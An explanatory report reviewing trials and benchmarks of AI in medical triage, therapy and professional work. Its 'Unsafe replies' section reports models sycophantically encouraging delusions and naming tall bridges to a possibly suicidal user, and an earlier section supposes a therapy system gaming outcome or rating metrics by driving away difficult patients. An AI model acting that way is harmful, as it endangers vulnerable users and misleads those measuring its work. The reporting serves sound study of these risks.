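Medicine leaves better records than law, mainly because tests and time often show who was right. The patient's history matters most for diagnosis. In a 1975 outpatient study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors recorded a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient. This diagnosis matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. An examination question that supplies the history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

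### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the medical history themselves. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was always exhausted and out of breath. The researchers gave them to 1,298 adults in Britain, who had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Each person was randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method and usually chose a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

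| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 45% |
| People in the control group | At least as often as people using the models | At least as often as people using the models |

The figures for the models' own choice of action come from AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, and the 45% figure comes from Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*.

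The two columns show different weaknesses. Accuracy in naming the condition fell by about 60 percentage points when the models received the scenario through a person instead of directly. Accuracy in choosing what to do fell by only about 11 points, because the models weren't good at it even when they received the scenario directly. A system can know that breathlessness after childbirth may mean a blood clot in the lung and still misjudge whether the woman should call an ambulance or wait until Monday to see her doctor.

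According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants often didn't know which facts the models needed. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different wordings, and mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. Only the first problem is purely about getting facts out of people.

An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* found the comparison with models alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written those queries. The objection is fair, but it is close to the trial's own point. Another limitation is that the participants weren't ill. Unlike a real patient, someone acting out a written scenario can't answer a question the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether light makes a headache worse.

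All three models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues from the trial that "the deficit is not knowledge". If so, a model that only knew more would do no better. A later trial, listed on the registry mirror Syfrah, has a similar design and uses DeepSeek.

### What newer models ask

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three much newer models, OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague, harmless-sounding message and the danger comes out later. They ran each case once with each model, for a total of twelve conversations.

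In nine of the twelve conversations, the model gave advice about home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When a patient who had been on a long journey reported a sore calf, all three suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything that might reveal a blood clot. They did better when a patient wrote "chest hurt", which was alarming enough to prompt questions and emergency warnings straight away.

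Hua and colleagues then added a short general instruction to the start of the same conversations. In it, they told the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency before giving advice, to object to risky plans, and to finish with a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. With this instruction, none of the twelve first replies gave home-care advice, and all asked at least three relevant questions. Ten conversations included a summary, up from none.

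This is a tiny study with invented patients, and each conversation ran only once. The researchers also scored the behaviour that their own instruction had asked for. It is still good evidence that part of the problem lies in how companies set up their products, and that part takes very little research to fix. The rest is harder, because a model can learn to ask questions first without knowing which question a particular patient needs. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

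*CARE-Bench* (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale. It tested how well 11 models, including GPT-5.5, judge how urgently patients need care. When the patient gave too little information, the models often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more details.

### How much depends on the test

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, showed that results about medical urgency depend on how researchers measure it. A study in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026 judged single responses and reported that the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, according to Advisory Board (2026).

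Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. It came from four written cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, each in 16 variants. The original prompt required a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of each case through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format.

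| Format | Emergencies rated less urgent than they were |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| The same facts in a patient's words, answered freely | 50% |
| The same facts in a patient's words, answered with a letter | 21% |

The 50% failure rate makes the advice look worse than it was. Every answer counted as a failure recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scorers had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no option between that and "emergency department now". In addition, 60% of the free-form answers recommended more urgent help depending on something the patient was to check or report, which a single-message test can't follow up. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write normally.

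The evidence that current models miss half of all emergencies is weak, and so is any claim that they have solved the problem, because none of these tests involved a human patient who might misunderstand or ignore the advice.

### AI beside a clinician in Kenya

The most favourable medical evidence comes from systems that work with a professional, who collects the facts. At Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer types up the visit. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

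*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. According to doctors who reviewed the notes, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. History-taking errors fell most, by 32%, so a model can apparently help officers get facts from patients by reminding them to ask. But the study wasn't randomized, and several of its authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

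A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), also used GPT-4o. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes from the AI group. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in that group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

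But patients in the two groups did about equally well. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the officer records, which leaves little room for improvement. The tool may have a small benefit but is unlikely to have a large one.

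The red alerts help to explain why the benefit was lost, as officers often didn't fully follow the model's good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. An officer might have a good reason to ignore an alert, such as a patient being unable to pay for another test, but the experts thought the officer's choice was justified only 28% of the time.

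The combination sometimes works very well. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She says that on any other day she would have missed its meaning and sent the child home. She credits the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. GPT-4o could explain what a murmur could mean, but it couldn't listen to the baby's heart and relied on what she typed.

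Neither study tested a newer model. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to reason better. Better reasoning would help less if officers kept wholly or partly ignoring four fifths of the alerts.

### AI that takes the history itself

Google has built a system called Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) that interviews patients. After greeting the patient and taking a history, it asks further questions to test possible diagnoses, then presents them and answers the patient's questions. It keeps a running list of likely diagnoses and missing facts, and uses it to choose the next question. This is much closer to a doctor's method than the behaviour Hua and colleagues found in ordinary chatbots.

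For years AMIE was tested only with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports its first test with real patients, at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second. A hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text in the days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched the screen, ready to intervene.

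The doctors never had to stop a conversation. They added a remark or correction three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. The researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice had been right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source of each answer rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's own staff, and its treatment plans as about equally appropriate and safe. They found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective.

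The comparison was uneven because the clinic's staff, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient and order tests. They also received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, which may have helped them reach their diagnoses.

The patients were also easier than average. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and took only people with a single problem who could use a computer in English. However, two patients had to leave the study because they raised excluded concerns during the chat, one about pregnancy and the other about mental health. In both cases, the reason in the clinic's appointment record was not what the patient really wanted to discuss. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that AMIE can find the concern behind the stated one, which looked so difficult in the Oxford trial.

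A newer version of AMIE can process video and audio. In the pilot study for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE and primary care doctors each consulted with patient actors by video. An automated system scored both AMIE and the doctors.

| Part of the consultation | AMIE, by text | AMIE, by video | Doctors, by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 78.3% | 81.7% | 72.5% |
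| Perception and examination | 42.5% | 70.4% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 92.5% | 97.5% | 76.2% |

Only the lead in reasoning is clearly larger than the margin of error. The most striking change is in AMIE's own examination score, which rose by 28 points once it could see and hear the patient. Some of the apparent lack of clinical skill in text-only systems was therefore due to their inability to see and hear patients. However, the patients were actors with scripts, who already knew which symptoms mattered and had no reason to hide any, which may not be true of real patients.

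Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger test, a randomized trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health.

### Knowledge, questions and responsibility

Lack of knowledge explains less and less of the gap between examinations and practice. The three models in the Oxford trial already named 95% of the conditions from a full description, and GPT-4o was usually right when it raised a red alert in Nairobi. The remaining gap is mostly in practical judgement. Models still make mistakes that experienced professionals avoid about how urgent a problem is, which plan a clinic can afford, or whether a real court decision supports the argument in a brief.

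Getting facts out of people is a bigger obstacle for ordinary chatbots, but AMIE makes it hard to argue that AI can't do it. Using a 2025 model, the system took good histories from cooperative patients who had one problem and wanted help. That doesn't show it could do the same with patients who lie or minimize, or with legal clients. A patient usually gains by telling a doctor the truth, while the café owner may think that the text message will lose her the case or that her lawyer will stop believing her. The legal trials with students didn't test this skill, so the evidence is much stronger for medicine than for law.

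The studies here don't show whether an AI system can take responsibility for a case. In Boston, one doctor watched every conversation and another saw the patient afterwards. In Nairobi, the officer made every decision. No study left an AI system in charge until the case ended, with nobody to correct a date or overrule a plan. This is partly because of permission and liability, which have little to do with skill. But seeing a case through is also a skill, which includes deciding when there are enough facts to act, noticing that the patient never went to hospital, and changing the plan when the treatment fails.

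These gaps would close at different speeds if AI took over AI research. Automated researchers might need only days to improve the questions a chatbot asks, since a short instruction already changes so much. Showing that patients do better as a result would take longer. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions. At the rate they enrolled people, reaching that number would take almost two and a half years. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day, and about 62% of the patients the researchers screened were eligible, so the same clinics could enroll enough patients in a little over five months if every eligible patient took part. A similar trial in law would have to wait for the disputes to end, and many would be settled in ways that reveal little about who gave the better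 advice.

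## Therapy: what the work demands and how AI systems have done

The depressed patient from the opening case has walked out on two therapists and answers most questions with "fine". A new therapist has to find out what is wrong by talking to him, because there is no equivalent of the blood test a doctor can order for suspected ketoacidosis. She also has to treat him through those same conversations.

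### A course of treatment

The therapist starts with an assessment. She asks her client how long he has felt like this, whether he has thought about suicide, and what went wrong with his last two therapists. Then they have to agree on a plan. He may want to go back to work, while she thinks he first has to stop spending whole days in bed. If she imposes her plan, he will probably leave again.

They spend much of the next few weeks on technique. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), she helps him notice thoughts such as "nobody at work wants me back", test them against what happens, and gradually do the things he has been avoiding. Suppose he arrives at the fifth session having done none of it. She asks why, he takes the question as a reproach, and he tells her everything is fine. Therapists call a strain like this a rupture. To repair it, she has to notice it, raise it without making it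 worse, and perhaps admit that the task was too hard.

If a patient remarks that his family would be better off without him, the therapist drops the day's plan, asks him directly about suicide and may have to involve other people. She also eventually has to end the treatment, preparing him for a possible relapse and accepting that he can manage without her. A company that sells a chatbot by monthly subscription has little reason to train it to end treatment.

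In 2024, *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* argued that models could perform single techniques, such as suggesting an alternative to a negative belief, but were far from replacing a whole therapy. Most studies since then have covered one session or a few weeks, so they provide more evidence on technique than on repairing a strained relationship with a client or ending therapy.

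### The therapeutic alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between therapist and patient. According to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, the usual definition has three parts: agreement on the goals, agreement on the tasks, and an emotional bond.

Patients with a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better. *Psychotherapy Works* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 treatments, that found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in results. If both measures follow a bell curve, a patient with an above-average alliance has about a 59% chance of an above-average result, compared with 41% for a patient with a below-average alliance.

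Psychologists dispute whether the alliance between therapist and patient causes patients to improve. Most of the studies measured it only once during treatment, and by then some patients may already have felt better and liked their therapist more as a result. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* traces part of the controversy to the medical model, which leaves little room for a healing relationship because it assumes that a treatment should work whoever provides it, as antibiotics do.

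The alliance between patient and therapist probably contributes to improvement, but nobody knows how much. Over the first seven sessions, the same patient tends to have milder symptoms when the alliance is better, which suggests that each influences the other. Therapists who form better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which is harder to explain by patients warming to their therapist as they recover.

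A therapist and client can form a therapeutic alliance without meeting in person. *Responsible Relations*, a review of therapy by text, found that a stronger alliance predicted better results in six of the seven treatments where researchers had tested the link.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Slow recovery makes it hard to train an AI system for therapy, and patients who drop out make it harder. Suppose 100 people start treatment. Sixty stay and improve by 8 points on a depression questionnaire, and forty leave without improving. The average gain is 4.8 points, but a developer who measures only those who finish will get 8. By that measure, a system could look like a better therapist by driving away its most difficult patients.

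Patients' approval is also a poor guide to the quality of therapy. A man with social anxiety might ask a chatbot whether he can skip a colleague's party. If it tells him to stay at home and look after himself, he will be grateful but probably more afraid of the next party. A CBT therapist would encourage him to go, because avoidance maintains the fear, but a model trained on his ratings would learn to tell him he can stay at home.

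Heavy use does not mean that treatment is working. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, gave 540 adults either digital CBT workbooks or Limbic Care, an app that delivers similar material in conversation. By the app maker's measure, the app was 2.4 times as engaging as the workbooks, but after six weeks it was only as effective.

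### The Therabot trial

Therabot comes from a research centre at Dartmouth and, according to Valley News (2026), was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four if they wanted.

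Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group for all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. The differences were large for a psychological treatment, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations. Users spent an average of six hours with the chatbot in the first four weeks, about as long as seven ordinary therapy sessions. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

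Staff supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including talk of suicide. That is about one for every seven users, though some interventions may have involved the same person. Staff also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, a small number for the roughly 27,000 messages that users sent.

Many depressed people improve by themselves, so a waiting list is useful for showing what would have happened without Therabot, but it can't show why Therabot's users did better. They knew they were getting a new treatment, had a daily reason to think about their mood, and had someone checking on them. A good workbook with daily reminders might have helped as much, and Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active treatment.

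### Stronger comparisons

Several later trials made such comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot and ChatGPT had nearly equal effects, both too small to be clinically important.

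In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot running GPT-3.5, a very old model, to psychology and psychiatry students with three months' training, or to no treatment. The researchers told both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI. Anxiety fell in both groups, but neither did reliably better than the untreated group. The students' clients still felt they had benefited more than the chatbot's users did. Since both groups had heard the same thing about their therapist, the difference probably came from the conversations.

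The largest trial gave better results. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. Kai's users ended up about two points less anxious than either other group on a 21-point scale. However, the Kai users' scores fell by only 0.9 points, and the rest of the gap arose because the other groups got worse.

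Kai's advantage over group therapy is also less impressive than it sounds. One psychologist led about 20 students for 90 minutes a week, which would give each student four and a half minutes to talk if they shared the time equally. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it. The group sessions were also a weak comparison because they had no measurable effect on anxiety compared with waiting. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* describes a report by the same researchers on 995 students, but that report's figures are almost identical, so it is probably not independent evidence.

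| Trial | What the AI competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Waiting list | Large benefit |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Waiting list and large-group therapy | Small improvement in anxiety while both other groups worsened |
| Huang and colleagues | No treatment and trained students | No reliable benefit over no treatment |
| McFadyen and colleagues | CBT workbooks | More use, same effect |
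| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT | Nearly the same effect |

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials. On average, generative AI reduced depression by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and this result became uncertain under a stricter calculation. The effect on anxiety wasn't statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients beyond three months.

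Two other reviews of chatbots report larger average effects, but with similar doubts. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found an effect of 0.46 on depression, with a margin of error that included zero. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that students' depression and anxiety improved by a little over 0.4 compared with little or no treatment, but found no reliable benefit over other conversation programs.

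Woebot, a scripted chatbot that predates ChatGPT by years, reduced depression with an effect size of about 0.44 in its first trial, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. That trial lasted two weeks and compared Woebot with written information, so its result isn't directly comparable with those of later trials. Models have become far more capable since then, but the measured benefit to patients hasn't obviously grown. One reason may be that trials take so long to run and publish that most of the models they tested were obsolete by the time the results appeared.

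### Side by side with human therapists

The most careful comparison with therapists covers only one part of their job, giving written feedback on homework. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups followed a nine-week online CBT programme. In four of them, participants got weekly feedback from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these participants truthfully who was writing and deliberately misled the rest.

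Anxiety scores fell from around 40 to about 28 with feedback from AI and to about 26 with feedback from a therapist. Neither who wrote the feedback nor who was said to have written it made a measurable difference to symptoms, side effects or the sense of a relationship. Three quarters of participants had expected a human to help them more.

If the groups were about equal in size, around 88 people received each kind of feedback. That is about half the number needed per group for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a small advantage for the therapists. A psychologist also checked every AI reply before it was sent, though none needed changing. The programme itself probably produced much of the benefit, whichever kind of feedback people received.

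Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) compared whole sessions in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. They had 227 people talk to a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with the "Limbic Layer", software that adds clinical reasoning. Twenty-two expert clinicians then graded the transcripts without knowing who had conducted each session. The models with the layer scored higher than the therapists on every aspect of competence, including empathy, and 43% higher than the ordinary models.

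Limbic sells the layer, and its own team ran the study. The clinicians graded how well a session was conducted, and a session can look excellent to an expert reader without helping the patient. In the company's data on recovery, 52% of the app users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But exposure was not random, and people who are getting better may be more willing to do structured exercises.

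Limbic is not the only AI system to score well on empathy. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that rated a chatbot on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbot was strikingly empathic but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the person it was talking to, which is the opposite of what people usually expect from a machine.

One explanation is that warm sentences are common in the text models learn from, and readers recognize them immediately. Choosing the right exercise for a patient after the last one failed depends on what has happened over several weeks. Readers' ratings of empathy are therefore decent evidence that models can write the way a good therapist talks, but weaker evidence that they have the skill to keep the man who says "fine" from leaving a third time, which requires judging when a warm reply is the wrong one.

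### Unsafe replies

Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested models of the time, including GPT-4o, against standards for therapists. To look for stigma, they had models read short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and answer questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed prejudice against people with some conditions. They also gave the models messages like those patients might send in a crisis. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and some models named bridges despite the possible suicide risk.

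Models also encouraged delusions. Moore and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Larger and newer models did no better. One would expect this from systems trained to please, because the safe reply to a delusion or a veiled suicidal remark is often unwelcome.

A group at Brown University found similar problems in longer exchanges. According to Origo's *Ezt az egy dolgot soha ne kérje a ChatGPT-től!* (2026), seven trained counsellors talked to models instructed to act as CBT therapists, and three clinical psychologists studied the transcripts. They identified 15 kinds of ethical risk, including replies that reinforced harmful beliefs and failures to direct people in crisis towards help.

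These studies used models that are now old, and companies have had good reason to fix the most embarrassing replies. They can also easily train a model to handle a fixed list of dangerous messages. Problems that build up over a conversation may take longer to fix. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, reports that leading models still had substantial gaps in consistency and safety, particularly when a case needed follow-up over several exchanges.

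### Whether the patient needs a person

Moore and colleagues also raise an objection that better replies could not answer. They argue that a therapeutic alliance requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. A therapist who tells a patient she was worried about him last week may have lost sleep over it. Her patience takes effort, and on this view, knowing that is part of what helps him.

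The opposing view is that patients come to therapy to get better, and whatever makes them better is good therapy. On this view, if a machine's patients recover as often as a therapist's, its lack of an inner life doesn't make its therapy worse.

The Swedish trial is about as direct a test as anyone has made. Neither having a real therapist nor the label had a measurable effect. If being understood by a person were an important part of the treatment, the people with a real therapist should have done clearly better, and if believing in a person were enough, the label should have mattered. Some people who had received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

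Defenders of human therapists can reply that those people were mistaken, and that falsely believing you are understood is worth less than being understood, even if both lead to the same questionnaire answers. After the trial, only about one in five participants wanted to know who had written their feedback. The others may not have cared, or may have preferred not to find out.

"Therapy" also covers too many things for one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* starts with a list that includes dance therapy, CBT and psychedelic-assisted treatment. Someone who wants to stop dreading meetings may need only weekly comments on homework, and if the dread goes away, it's hard to see why it should matter whether a person or software wrote them. A man who trusts nobody may need to practise falling out and making up with a person who could have given up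 on him, which software that never takes offence can't offer.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what to measure. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. But Shoshani and colleagues warn that strong attachment to chatbots could deepen loneliness over time, and an anxiety score after 12 weeks can't show whether it does. Researchers would have to check a year later whether those students had more friends. If they did, much of the case for requiring a human therapist would disappear. The remaining claim would be that therapy is by definition something one person does with another, and no evidence bears on that.

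### Mild and severe cases

Nearly all the favourable evidence concerns mild or moderate problems. The average student in the Kai trial had mild symptoms, and Shoshani and colleagues excluded people who were psychotic, acutely suicidal, or already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Licensed clinicians reviewed any message the system flagged as dangerous. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress improved no more with Kai than on the waiting list. Therabot's users had more serious depression and anxiety, but *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that those in its eating-disorder group were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have an established one.

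For mild cases, a supervised chatbot probably helps a little more than no treatment, and may do about as well as a therapist at commenting on exercises in a structured programme. For severe depression, psychosis or a suicidal crisis, there is hardly any trial evidence of benefit, and the safety tests are discouraging. That doesn't prove current systems would fail, since researchers have understandably kept such patients out of trials.

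A large clinic could test whether a system is safe in a crisis without taking decades. By a standard rule of thumb, if a system handles 300 crises without a mistake, its developers can be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1%. At Therabot's rate of one safety intervention for every seven users, reaching 300 would take about 2,100 people over two months. A human would need to be ready to take over each of those conversations, and a single failure would mean restarting the count with a larger target.

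### Where the skill came from

None of these systems learned therapy from doing AI research. More than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours developing Therabot, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. Limbic built its layer specifically for clinical reasoning, and it helped models from four companies about equally. The layer should have added very little if the models' general ability had been enough.

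The trial by Kuta and colleagues is evidence on the other side, because ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as a chatbot designed for therapy. The two results may be compatible. Limbic's clinicians graded skill in delivering CBT, which specialist work can clearly improve. Kuta and colleagues measured how people felt, and a mildly unhappy person may benefit as much from any sympathetic conversation. ChatGPT's results come from general training on human text, which is also different from research ability. Nobody seems to have tested whether making a model better at AI research changes how its patients do.

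Kai complicates Reed's argument that professional skill has to come from practice with real clients. Its developers used artificial training data and simulations that clinicians had designed, but no real therapy conversations. Kai's benefit was small and the cases were mild, but the benefit was still larger than one would expect if Reed were right. Automated researchers could produce such simulations far faster than Kai's developers did, but they would still need someone who could judge whether the simulated patients were realistic, as the clinicians did for Kai.

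## Context, trust and permission to practise

Even if Kai's developers had simulated patients perfectly, and the system that practised on them was as good as the best therapist in Chicago, the company couldn't legally offer it there as a therapist, because Illinois has allowed only licensed people to provide therapy since August 2025. That legal barrier wouldn't be evidence that the system lacked skill. Other failures are harder to interpret, because an AI system that does a professional's job badly may lack the skill, information that only people on site have, the authority to act, or the client's trust.

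| What is missing | How to tell |
|---|---|
| Skill | A competent professional with the same files, tools and permissions would have succeeded |
| Local information | That professional would have failed too, but a colleague who had worked there for a year would have succeeded |
| Authority | The work is right, but a law or an employer requires somebody else to do it or approve it |
| Trust | The client would have acted on the same words if they had come from a person |

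### Sound advice that a client ignores

Suppose the café owner in the rent dispute asks an AI system for advice instead of a lawyer. The system has read the text message in which she promised to pay, and it tells her to accept the landlord's offer of £15,000 by Friday. The advice is sound, but she doesn't settle by then.

To find out why, the developers could give the same file to an experienced solicitor. If he gives much the same advice, and clients like her ignore him just as often, the system's legal skill probably isn't the problem. Perhaps she has a tax bill due that week and can't raise the money. Her accountant knows this, but it isn't in the file. If it had been, the system would have suggested asking to pay in instalments. Or perhaps she told the system to accept, without realizing that it has no authority to send letters for her. Or she may doubt that a computer can know how a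 judge will view a leaking roof. The developers could test that by sending identical advice to many similar clients, half of them under a solicitor's name, much as the Swedish trial did with therapists' feedback.

One weakness of the comparison with the solicitor is that a good solicitor wouldn't rely only on the file. He would ask whether she could find the money, and ring her on Thursday if he hadn't heard from her. If the system could have done the same and didn't, part of what looks like a lack of information or trust is a lack of skill. A fair test has to let the human ask anything the system was free to ask.

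The clinical officers in the Nairobi trial often didn't fully follow medically sound alerts. They may not have trusted the tool, or they may have had information about the patient or the clinic that the tool lacked. Showing some officers the same alerts under a senior doctor's name would help to separate these explanations.

### What people in the office know

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell. A barrister may hear from a witness's voice that he is about to concede, and be unable to explain how she knew. People mostly get this tacit knowledge through practice. Other local knowledge is easy to put into words, but nobody has done so. Everyone at a law firm may know that a certain landlord always settles in the week before the hearing. Someone could tell an AI system this in ten seconds, or the system could work it out from old emails if the firm let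 it read them.

New employees lack local knowledge too. The 2025 essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the example of a support specialist at a software company, who has to learn the common problems, how to navigate the internal documents and whom to ask for help. On the first day, a person with the same access would do as badly as an AI system. By the third month, the person would have learned most of this, while a system that can't learn on the job would still be failing. So the result of the test depends on when someone applies it, and a failure first caused by missing information becomes a lack of skill if the system never learns that information.

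### Self-contained tasks and whole projects

Tests of professional work differ in how much of this information they give the AI system. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at OpenAI, supplies nearly all of it. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. In each task, the AI system gets a request and usually some files, and produces a document, spreadsheet or similar piece of work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compare the system's work with a professional's without being told which is which.

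Patwardhan and colleagues left out of GDPval tasks that involve a lot of tacit knowledge, communication between people, or personal information, and they put the full context into each request. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context for itself. A GDPval score therefore mostly measures skill when someone else has already supplied the context.

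*APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a test with more irrelevant material. Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces. In one task, which Brand and Burnham (2026) describe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the system has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. It has to find the relevant documents in a file store that also holds another client's papers and other countries' privacy laws. This is closer to office work, but the folders contain everything the system needs.

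The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 whole projects that freelancers had already done, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. The brief and files for each project are clean and complete.

| Test | Average time for a professional | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
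| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 24% (January 2026) | 82.4% (autumn 2026, with fewer tasks) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) |

GDPval and APEX-Agents scores measure different things. A GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 a month later. To pass an APEX-Agents task, a system has to meet every criterion at the first attempt. Mercor, the company behind the test, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. But Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* gives only 240 tasks, half the original number, so some of the rise in scores may come from changes to the test.

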